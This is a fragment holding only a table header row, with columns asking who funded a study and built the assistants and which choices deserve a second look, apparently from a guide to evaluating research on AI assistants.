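| Who paid for the study, and who built the assistants | Which choices deserve a second look |
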